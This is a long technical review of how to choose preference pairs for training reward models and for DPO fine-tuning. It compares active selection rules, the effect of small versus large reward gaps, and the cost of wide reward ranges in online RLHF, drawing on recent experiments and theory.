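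It isn't clear that people could reliably compare responses to different prompts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons assume a single reward scale behind all judgments. A reward model can always score both responses, but a person asked whether a poem is better than an answer about chicken may have no stable basis for choosing. Because the experiments used a reward model as the annotator, they also leave out raters who disagree with one another or overlook a mistake.

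Both measures depend only on the order of the learned scores. The experiments are good evidence that determinant selection learns the order of responses from fewer labels, but they don't test whether it also estimates gap sizes better. The argument that it does comes from the theory of optimal design.

### Results from 2026

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explicitly aim to get the order of responses right. They argue that determinant selection is the wrong rule for this goal because it selects pairs with wide margins of error even when the whole interval lies on one side of zero and the better response is already clear. Their rule subtracts the size of each fitted gap from its margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result. With a margin of two standard errors, the values in the chicken pool are 0 for the near-copies, 0 for the extra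 tips, 4 for the trade-off and −2.3 for the extreme pair.

A negative value means that the order is settled, so the rule skips the pair, however uncertain the size of its gap is. This saves many labels if only the order matters. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 logit and one with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Zhao and Jun's result implies that their rule needs about 200 labels, while a rule that evens out the margins of error needs about 10,000.

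They tested the rule on pairs from Anthropic's dataset, using the existing human labels, batches of 50 and fixed features from a 2B model. The rule gave the most accurate reward model, averaged over 50 runs. Determinant selection improved quickly and then stalled. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie led to slow improvement at first but eventually almost caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, the new rule's advantage over determinant selection was small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

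Choosing the closest pairs did much worse in a test on artificial data, where 40 of 100 pairs had small gaps and nearly all of their feature differences lay along one line. The method concentrated its labels on those pairs, which left the model uncertain about most of the others. The near-copies in the chicken pool waste labels in the same way.

Choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality has also worked well. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models to each prompt and had another language model judge one pair per prompt. An ensemble of small networks estimated the responses' scores and the uncertainty in them. The team then trained an ordinary reward model on the chosen pairs and separately fine-tuned a language model on them with DPO.

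| Selection method | What it selects | Reward model benchmark, gain | Four language model benchmarks, mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference probability | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One response likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
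| DeltaUCB | The pair whose gap could plausibly be the largest | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Both methods that look for wide gaps beat random selection. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these methods did better than models trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Gains are relative to the model before training, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 on the reward model benchmark as noise.

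The experiments differ in several ways that may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found. Responses from thirty language models vary more in quality than ten responses from one source. DeltaUCB also adds a margin for uncertainty to the fitted gap, so it explores more than a method that simply picks the largest difference. And the benchmark tests whether the reward model picks the right response, which doesn't require it to get the size of the gap right. The results still show that low Fisher information about a gap's size is no reason to expect poor training data for ranking.

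Selection may also bring no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the language model generates new responses throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. Its method first selects the prompts on which the language model is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest fitted gaps. Across four language models of up to 7B parameters, and judges ranging from a weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5, the method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

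Active selection's clearest benefit was stability in one setting where training was fragile. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. The standard deviation across the runs with random selection was 15.9 points, which suggests that a few of them collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the language model's own responses are varied enough for random pairs to teach it well. They tested only one selection method, which used neither entropy nor determinant selection of pairs, so their result mainly gives reason to doubt that active selection is worth the extra computation, and is weaker evidence about those two rules.

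### Adaptive comparative judgement

Exam boards had to choose which pairs to compare before reward model developers did. In comparative judgement, assessors read two students' essays at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) describe an adaptive version in which the software increasingly pairs essays of similar quality as judgments accumulate. It does this because p(1 − p) is highest for close pairs. Each essay also appears in many comparisons, which can link the two ends of the scale.

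The method has produced very high reliability figures. In a trial with 564 geography essays and 23 teachers and examiners, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores is real:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores)

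If the estimated scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits and a typical standard error of 0.8, the reliability is 1 − 0.64/4, or 0.84.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing substantially inflates this statistic. It could exceed 0.8 even when the outcomes were random.

A likely cause is that comparing essays with similar scores can't reveal a false gap between high and low scorers. When outcomes are random, some essays win their first few comparisons by luck and get high scores. The software then pairs them with other high-scoring essays. They win about half of these comparisons, as the model predicts for essays with equal scores, so their scores stay high. Against low-scoring essays, they would also have won only about half, and the model would have had to move the two groups' scores closer together.

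According to Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, the statistic may also be too high when assessors apply different standards. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that under adaptive pairing the most common penalty for keeping score estimates finite can bias them substantially, and that other penalties do better. In a reward model, the training penalty and the rule for selecting pairs may therefore jointly distort the gaps between scores.

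*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent comparison of selection rules. It simulated ranking 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item. Each item's quality varied around its true value from one comparison to the next, with a standard deviation from almost 0 to 10 points. The spread between items was about 15 points. The researchers ran each setting 50 times.

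Entropy selection recovered the ranking best when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 5 points, though its lead shrank as the noise grew. At 10 points, a rule based on separation did better. This rule selects the pair with the highest expected gain in the reliability statistic, weighting the gain from each possible outcome by its probability. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, it left 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9% for entropy selection. Jayasinghe and colleagues think entropy selection favors pairs whose uncertainty comes only from noise. But even at 10 points, entropy selection gave the better estimate of how uncertain each item's rank was.

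After 450 comparisons, entropy selection had also covered only 49% of the 105 possible pairs among 15 items. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random raised coverage to 72%, but the final rankings were no better and sometimes slightly worse. Pairs with wide gaps probably made up much of the uncovered half, so a ranking can be accurate even if most of these pairs were never compared directly.

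Another of their experiments shows how little a ranking measure depends on gap sizes. At a standard deviation of 5 points, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses hardly changed the ranking's accuracy. Half of those tosses go the wrong way, so about 15% of the labels on even the most lopsided pair would be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that limits the gap that a direct comparison can show to 1.7 logits, and a developer who looked only at the ranking would not notice this limit.

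### Errors in the early model

Every rule that uses fitted gaps inherits the model's mistakes, and early in training the model has seen few labels. New labels correct some of these mistakes. If the model gives two answers nearly equal scores when the true gap is 8 logits, entropy selection will send the pair to raters, almost all of whom will choose the same answer, and the fitted gap will grow quickly.

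When a reward model overestimates the gap between two answers, the error can persist. Suppose the true gap is 2 logits but the model's estimate is 8. Determinant selection will then use 0.0003 for p(1 − p) instead of 0.105, undervaluing the pair by a factor of about 300. Raters may never see the pair, and the model gets no evidence against its estimate unless related pairs supply some. Similarly, if the model scores a dangerous answer 6 logits above a safe one, entropy selection and determinant selection would both pass over the pair, even though a single label favoring the safe answer would be strong evidence of the error.

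Inflated gaps make this worse. Pukdee and colleagues' reward models, for example, had average margins of around 10. At a gap of 10 logits, p(1 − p) is about 5,500 times smaller than at a tie, and differences in features could rarely offset that. With such a model, determinant selection would concentrate on near-tied pairs, much as entropy selection does.

BALD is less prone to this problem if its distribution of plausible weights is wide enough to include the true weights. Retraining after small batches also helps, as does choosing some pairs at random. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing up to 20% of pairs at random did little harm to the ranking.

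### Unreliable labels on near-tied pairs

Raters disagree on near-tied pairs even when they behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the Fisher information already accounts for that disagreement. The problem is influences on raters that the model omits, which can decide the outcome when a pair is nearly tied.

Suppose raters favour longer answers by 0.25 logits, and the worse answer is longer. If the true gap is 0.1 logits, only 46% of raters will prefer the better answer, and collecting more labels will make the wrong order look more certain. If the true gap is 2 logits, 85% will still prefer the better answer. A method that selects near-tied pairs therefore fills the dataset with the comparisons that such biases distort most.

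Entropy selection can also go wrong when raters are inattentive. As in Xing's model, hurried raters may overlook a dangerous error and split almost evenly. The reward model then fits a gap close to zero, so entropy selection picks similar pairs for more labeling. If the same hurried raters label them, the new labels will reinforce the mistake. A developer would do better to give those pairs to a few careful raters, but can't tell from the fitted gap alone which near-tied pairs need them.

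There is little good data on how much less reliable people are on near-tied pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of wide gaps partly to cleaner labels, but they used a language model as the annotator and didn't test the explanation on people. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated all of their noise, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has too few repeat judgments to settle the question.

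Choosing pairs whose fitted rewards differ by about 2 logits is a reasonable precaution, because labelers' small habits can't reverse the order of the two responses at that gap. The gap is also close to the best one for learning the scale of the rewards. However, each label carries 42% as much information about the pair's own gap as a label on a tied pair would.

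## Training on small-gap and large-gap pairs compared

A label carries the most Fisher information about the reward gap between two responses when they are nearly tied, and the most about the scale of the rewards when the gap is about 2.4 logits. Developers who build training pairs for DPO usually look for much wider gaps. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In most experiments, clearly separated pairs train better language models than close ones, but some experiments show the reverse.

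### Pairs from different points of the reward distribution

The most detailed comparison is by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They generated 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores for each prompt roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. These can be paired in 21 ways. They used DPO to train four language models of 7B or 8B parameters separately on each pairing, for a total of 84 trained models.

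They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. A language model judges whether each answer is better than a reference model's answer, and the benchmark adjusts the win rate for length because judges tend to favour long answers. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ did best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 23.75% before DPO to 48.18%, while pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ raised it to 34.63%, less than half the improvement. No pairing made a model worse than it was before training.

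The researchers repeated some of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest score chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |

The win rate rises steeply as the rejected response's score drops further below the chosen one's, then changes little between μ and μ − 2σ. It falls by 7 to 11 points when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one.

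This fall explains why the usual recipe, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, gets worse when developers sample many responses. Its win rate was 45.23% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.3σ for 5 responses and 5.9σ for 400. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the highest–lowest pairs had the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked but not the best win rate. The lowest of 400 responses may also be bad in an unusual way, such as being garbled, and would then teach the model little about choosing between two competent answers.

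### Other results that favour wide gaps

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit. A language model checks whether each response meets each constraint. If the chosen response breaks a constraint, their method rewrites that constraint as its opposite, so that the response meets them all. The gap is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 pairs.

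| Gap (constraints) | Constraints met | Instructions fully met | Consecutive turns fully met | Second benchmark, mean of three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 44.1% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 44.2% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 41.7% | 67.0% |

A gap of two constraints does slightly better than the widest gaps on two of the measures, although the paper describes the widest gaps as consistently better. On the first benchmark, the clearest difference is between gaps of one and two constraints. The model met 71.9% of constraints before this training. Training on pairs that differed in only one constraint raised that by 9.0 points, compared with 11.3 points for the widest gaps.

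Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training the generator on the pair with the widest score gap worked better than training on all six pairs, and training on the closest pair worked worst.

### A sweep over minimum rating margins

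Direct Nash Optimization is an iterative form of DPO that keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set minimum. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues varied that minimum from one to five in experiments run in 2024 (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). In each of three iterations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated those responses and one of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers measured the trained model's win rate against GPT-4o.

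| Minimum margin | Selected pairs | Mean rating of chosen responses | Mean rating of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The win rates span only 2.4 points, while the sampling error on the difference between two unadjusted win rates is about 2.5 points with 805 questions. The researchers also trained each model only once. The sweep therefore gives no clear evidence that the margin matters.

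The comparison also can't rule out an effect of the margin, because the number of pairs changed by a factor of 82. At the paper's batch size of 32, one pass over the selected pairs takes about 4,600 updates at a margin of one and 57 at a margin of five. If each large-gap pair is more useful, having fewer of them could have cancelled the advantage. The mix of pairs also changed, with GPT-4o's own response chosen in about 30% of pairs at margins one and two and in 35% to 38% at higher margins.

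No run used only close pairs, since a minimum gap of one also admits pairs that differ by five. Tsai and colleagues also didn't train on unfiltered pairs. The most useful result may be the last row, where 1,815 widely separated pairs worked about as well as 148,764 pairs with gaps of all sizes above the minimum.

### Results that favour small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. The implicit reward gap is the difference between the scores that DPO assigns to the chosen and rejected responses, based on how much training has changed their probabilities. Qi and colleagues calculated these gaps with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO. They then used the tenth of each dataset with the smallest gaps to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B and a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

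| Dataset | Reward model accuracy: random tenth | Smallest gaps | All pairs | DPO win rate: random tenth | Smallest gaps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

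Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps gave better results than training on a random tenth in all eight comparisons. The differences in DPO win rate are only about one percentage point, so the reward model results are stronger evidence. Small-gap pairs also gave better results than pairs chosen by SDPO, a selection method that favours large gaps, although SDPO also avoids pairs on which reward models are uncertain. On the safety questions in the reward model benchmark, the Skywork model trained on the smallest gaps scored 84.5%, compared with 80.1% for all pairs and 77.8% for a random tenth.

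However, Qi and colleagues rank the gaps with their signs, so a gap of −5 counts as smaller than a gap of 0.1. The first pairs selected are those where the scoring model strongly prefers the response that the dataset marks as rejected. Reward models often disagree with a fifth or more of the labels in a test set, so the selected tenth could consist entirely of pairs where the model disagrees with the label. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for training on pairs that another model gets wrong than for training on near-tied pairs.

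Selecting only the most contested pairs can also reduce accuracy. When Qi and colleagues kept only 5% of SHP this way, accuracy dropped to 62.8%, compared with 68.8% for a random 10%. A shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork subset that gave 75.9%. Many of the labels that conflict most with the scoring model's output may be wrong.

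The strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model can also change the result. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce results from β-DPO, an earlier method. At a penalty strength of 0.1, small-gap data gave a win rate of 43.0% and large-gap data only 7.0%. At 0.5, the figures were 33.0% and 31.0%. Someone who tested only the weaker penalty would have concluded that large-gap data is far worse. But the best penalty strength evidently depends on more than the gap, because Xiao and colleagues used 0.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and still got good results from large-gap pairs.

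### Wrong labels among close pairs

A scoring error reverses a label only if the error is larger than the true gap, so close pairs have more wrong labels. Suppose the error in a measured gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and all true gaps are equally plausible before scoring. A pair with a measured gap of 0.5 has a 31% chance of being mislabeled. The chance is 16% at a gap of 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.1% at 3.

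Huang, Lin and colleagues explain their results by noting that if two responses appear to differ in only one constraint, a single mistaken check means they don't differ at all, whereas responses that appear to differ in three would still differ in two. Chen, Lin and colleagues likewise argue that very small score differences are mostly noise.

Label errors probably account for part of the disadvantage of close pairs. They can't easily account for the poor results from pairs that use the lowest-scoring responses, because those pairs should have the fewest wrong labels. Still, a wide measured gap doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Less is More* (2025) finds that the pairs with the widest gaps according to one strong reward model can be ambiguous according to another with similar benchmark accuracy. Choosing the highest and lowest of many scores also selects for large scoring errors, since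 a response can reach the top or bottom partly by being misjudged.

### Better chosen responses

The highest-scoring of many responses is better than a typical one, so a method that looks for wide gaps often improves the chosen responses too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that this is the main reason such methods work. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, and derive the model that minimises the DPO loss:

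trained probability ∝ starting probability × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/τ),

where τ is the penalty strength. If τ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the starting probability cancels the frequency among rejected responses. The trained model then produces responses exactly as often as they appear among the chosen ones, so it can't do better on average than the chosen responses.

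The experiments vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the model when the rejected ones were held fixed, and it also helped when the quality gap between the two stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones were fixed.

The Direct Nash Optimization sweep fits this account. The chosen responses averaged ratings between 5.8 and 6.0 at every margin. The average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92 as the margin grew, but the win rate barely changed. Xiao and colleagues also found that when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring of five, raising the number of candidates for the chosen response from 5 to 200 improved most of their models.

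But only the rejected response changed between the 48.18% and 34.63% results in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The chosen response was at μ + 2σ in both cases, so better chosen responses can't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' formula suggests a reason. If the chosen and rejected responses are very similar, each kind of response appears about as often among the chosen as among the rejected, so the ratio is close to 1 and training changes little. Once the rejected responses are clearly different, making them even worse has a limited effect. This matches the flat part of Xiao and colleagues' results between μ and μ − 2σ, but not the fall at the lowest score.

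### Gaps measured by an outside scorer or by the model itself

Xiao and colleagues measured gaps with a separate reward model, while Qi and colleagues used the implicit scores of a language model trained with DPO. The same pair can have a large gap by the first measure and a small one by the second, which would suggest that one response really is better but the language model hasn't learned the difference.

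In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two by subtracting the size of the model's implicit gap from the size of the outside gap. Suppose the outside gap between two chicken answers is 6. If the model's own gap is 0.5, the pair's value is 5.5, which means the model has much to learn from it. If the model's gap is already 6, the value is 0. A pair with a gap of 0.5 on both measures also has a value of 0, and there is little to learn from it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the 40% of pairs with the highest values, and both models did better than with pairs selected by either gap alone.

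This makes the findings for large and small gaps compatible, except on pairs where the two models disagree. In one of Huang, Wu and colleagues' examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would look very useful for training. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the researchers ignored the signs. Qi and colleagues' ranking keeps the signs, so it would put such a pair near the top.

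Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with small gaps because they produce larger training updates. That argument applies to gaps calculated with the model being trained, but theirs came from a different model. Tsai and colleagues note that every pair has an implicit gap of zero when DPO begins, because the model is still identical to the starting model. Every label therefore has the same initial weight. A better explanation may be that the same pairs are hard for different models. When Qi and colleagues calculated the gaps with three model families, the resulting reward models had accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%.

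### A good language model or an accurate scale

None of these experiments measured whether a model learned the right size of gap. Win rates depend on the quality of a language model's answers, and reward model accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. The results can therefore show that large-gap pairs are good training data, but not that a model can learn from them how large the gaps are.

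Many of the experiments also used labels without the noise that the information calculations assume. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that a reward model's labels are deterministic, because it always picks the response it scores higher. Such labels show only the order of two responses, so near-tied pairs lose the noise that made them informative about the size of the gap.

The best pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot* may not be lopsided in the sense that nearly all human raters would agree on which response is better. Each matches a response scored μ + 2σ with one scored μ − 2σ, a gap of 4σ on ArmoRM's scale, and nobody has converted that gap into logits of human preference. If σ were 0.6 logits, the gap would be 2.4 logits, the best gap for learning scale from noisy raters. If σ were 2 logits, the gap would be 8 logits, and almost no rater would prefer the worse response.

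The difference in goals therefore removes much of the conflict with information theory, but it doesn't explain why the experiments disagree. The most promising explanation is the difference between outside and implicit gaps, although contested pairs and training settings also play a part.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would start with prompts that each have many responses and build sets of equal size from them, say 5,000 pairs per set. The researchers would do several training runs on each set, with the same number of updates in every run, and tune the penalty strength separately for each set. They could then change one thing at a time.

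| Explanation | Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Replace the labels on close pairs with the majority vote of twenty careful raters | Close pairs catch up with wide ones |
| Better chosen responses | Use the same chosen responses in the close and wide sets | The advantage of wide pairs disappears |
| Outside or implicit gaps | Combine large and small outside gaps with large and small implicit gaps | Wide outside gaps help most where the implicit gap is small |
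| Different goals | Measure errors in gap size as well as win rate | Different sets do best on the two measures |

Xiao and colleagues in effect made the second change, and the advantage of wide pairs remained. But they used automatic labels throughout, so the result could still reflect wrong labels among the close pairs.

The last change requires test pairs with known preference probabilities. For a pair on which 95% of raters agree, 200 independent labels would estimate the true gap of 2.9 logits with a standard error of about 0.3. Much wider gaps would be too expensive to measure directly, but researchers could simulate them by treating differences between a strong reward model's scores as true gaps in logits. They could then draw noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model and train new reward models on pairs with gaps of about 0.5, 2.4 or 6 logits. Comparing the fitted gaps with the true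 gaps on new pairs would test the prediction from information theory. Training language models with DPO on the same three sets would show whether the set that gives the most accurate fitted gaps also produces the best answers.

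## The cost of a wide reward range in online training

In each round of online training, raters compare new responses from the current model, and the developer updates the model on their labels. As the model improves, raters see better responses.

A fixed dataset limits how much a model can improve. Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution and that a developer chooses M pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the average reward can then rise by at most √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, even if every response in the dataset is a suitable answer to the prompt. The limit is 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 6.2 for 100 million, because the best response in an enormous random sample is only a little better than the best in a large one. The proof doesn't cover online training, where earlier labels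 influence which responses the model writes next.

Researchers usually judge an online method by its regret, the total reward the model loses over all rounds by not giving the best responses. They also count the labels it needs to bring the average reward lost below some small ε. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that under the Bradley–Terry model, every earlier guarantee for online training worsened exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest true scores a response can have.

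### From errors in probability to errors in reward

Labels are evidence about a preference probability, which the developer must convert into a reward gap. Near a true gap of Δ, the conversion is

reward error ≈ probability error / σ′(Δ).

The slope σ′(Δ) equals p(1 − p), which is also the Fisher information about Δ in one label. For a large gap the slope is about e^(−Δ), so converting the probability to a reward gap multiplies a small error in the probability by about e^Δ.

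| True gap (logits) | Slope of the logistic curve | Reward error from a probability error of 0.01 percentage points (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.000335 | 0.30 |

At a gap of 10 logits, the preference probability is only 0.0045 percentage points below 100%, so overestimating it by 0.005 points would make the gap look infinite.

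Earlier analyses contain the same factor. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) defines κ as the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible gaps, which is e^(R_max) + 2 + e^(−R_max). (The paper prints the exponents with an extra factor of 2 that doesn't follow from its definition.) The number of labels in its theorem is proportional to κ², because the error in a probability estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. With a range of 8 logits, κ² is about 8.9 million. That is too pessimistic for a single pair, because labels on a lopsided pair also vary less. Fisher information accounts for this and gives a factor of κ, or 2,983. Both factors grow exponentially with the range.

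Zhan and colleagues study agents that take a sequence of actions, and one of their remedies is to have people compare single actions instead of whole sequences. If each of 20 actions can lower the reward by up to 0.5 logits, two sequences can differ by up to 10 logits, but two actions differ by at most 0.5. When people compare single actions, the number of labels needed depends on the smaller range.

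Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, conclude that learning from preferences is little harder than learning from rewards under a wide range of preference models. However, they assume that the slope of the choice curve never falls below some number α, and the number of comparisons they need grows as 1/α². Under the Bradley–Terry model with a range of 8 logits, 1/α² is again 8.9 million. They also prove that without a lower limit on the slope, the best behaviour can be impossible to identify. For example, if raters always pick the better of two outcomes, we can't tell from their choices whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than a coin toss between a good one and a bad one.

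### Why a weak opponent stops teaching

The slope depends on the gap between the two responses in a comparison, so the choice of opponent matters. In Wang, Liu and Jin's method, raters judge a new sequence of actions only when its reward is still uncertain, and they always compare it with one fixed sequence from a random agent. Other methods compare the current model's responses with those of the starting model. In both cases, the model in training soon becomes much better than its opponent.

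Suppose the opponent's response scores 0 and the current model can write two responses, one scoring 8 and the other 10. The first beats the opponent with a probability of 0.99966 and the second with a probability of 0.99995. In 10,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about 3.4 times on average and the second about 0.5 times, so even that many labels might not show which is better. If raters compared the two responses directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time, and the majority of three labels would be right with a probability of 96%.

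Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that a wide reward range can stall online training for an exponentially long time. The methods they study use an optimism bonus, which favours reward functions under which the model could earn a high reward, among those that fit the labels about equally well. This leads the model to try responses whose rewards are uncertain. In their example, the three possible responses have rewards of 0, R_max − 2 and R_max, and the starting model almost always gives the worst one. If every comparison is against a response from the starting model, the two good responses may win every time, in which case the method assigns both the maximum reward.

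With a probability of at least 1/64, the model then stays at least 0.01 below the best achievable value for up to e^(R_max)/2 rounds, if the starting model produces good responses rarely enough. That is about 1,500 rounds for a range of 8 logits and 11,000 for 10. Both the probability and the shortfall are small, so the theorem rules out a good general guarantee for such methods but doesn't show that they usually fail.

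Taking both responses from the current model can also fail when the bonus encourages the wrong comparisons. In another of Li and Yan's examples, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The bonus measures rewards relative to a fixed reference that mostly gives the best response. If the first round misses that response, the bonus favours the other two, because their rewards relative to the best one remain uncertain. Raters then compare only those two with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty. With a probability of at least 0.16, the model spends e^(R_max/τ)/2 rounds at least 0.5 short of the best value, where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model.

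### How SE-POPO works

Chen and colleagues' method is called Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization, or SE-POPO. It divides training into intervals:

1. The starting model serves as the first opponent.
2. In each round, the current model and the opponent answer the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer.
3. The update fits the labels with the DPO loss and adds a bonus for the estimated probability that the model beats the opponent.
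4. At the end of the interval, a random mixture of the models from its rounds becomes the next opponent. Training restarts from the original starting model.
5. After about R_max intervals, the method returns the result of the last one.

Unlike earlier bonuses, this one depends on win probability instead of reward. A reward bonus differs between a response that might be 10 logits better than the opponent and one that might be 20 logits better, even though both would get nearly the same labels against that opponent. Win probability can't exceed 1, so a bonus based on it is almost the same for both responses.

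Chen and colleagues first bound the preference regret, which counts how much less often the model beats the opponent than the best response would. This regret grows with roughly the square root of the number of rounds, and the bound contains no factor for the reward range. A lemma then converts preference regret into reward regret. If the model's response is at most 1 logit better than the opponent's,

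shortfall in reward ≤ 20 × R_max × shortfall in win probability.

The proof has separate cases for how often each response beats the opponent. If the model's response has an advantage of at most 1 logit, it wins less than 75% of the time. So if the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the shortfall in win probability is at least 0.05. The inequality then holds because the shortfall in reward can't exceed R_max. It also holds if the model's response wins less than 45% of the time, because the best response wins at least half the time and the shortfall is again at least 0.05. In the remaining cases, both advantages lie between −0.5 and 1.5 logits, where the logistic curve is steep enough for the inequality to hold.

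The lemma fails when the model's response is far better than the opponent's, so SE-POPO replaces its opponent. The model can still make some progress against a weak opponent. In an invented example with a single prompt, the first opponent is 8 logits below the best response, and the model's win probability at the end of each interval is 5 percentage points below the best response's.

| Interval | Best response's win probability | Model's win probability | Model's gain over the opponent (logits) | Remaining gap to the best response (logits) |
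|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 94.97% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

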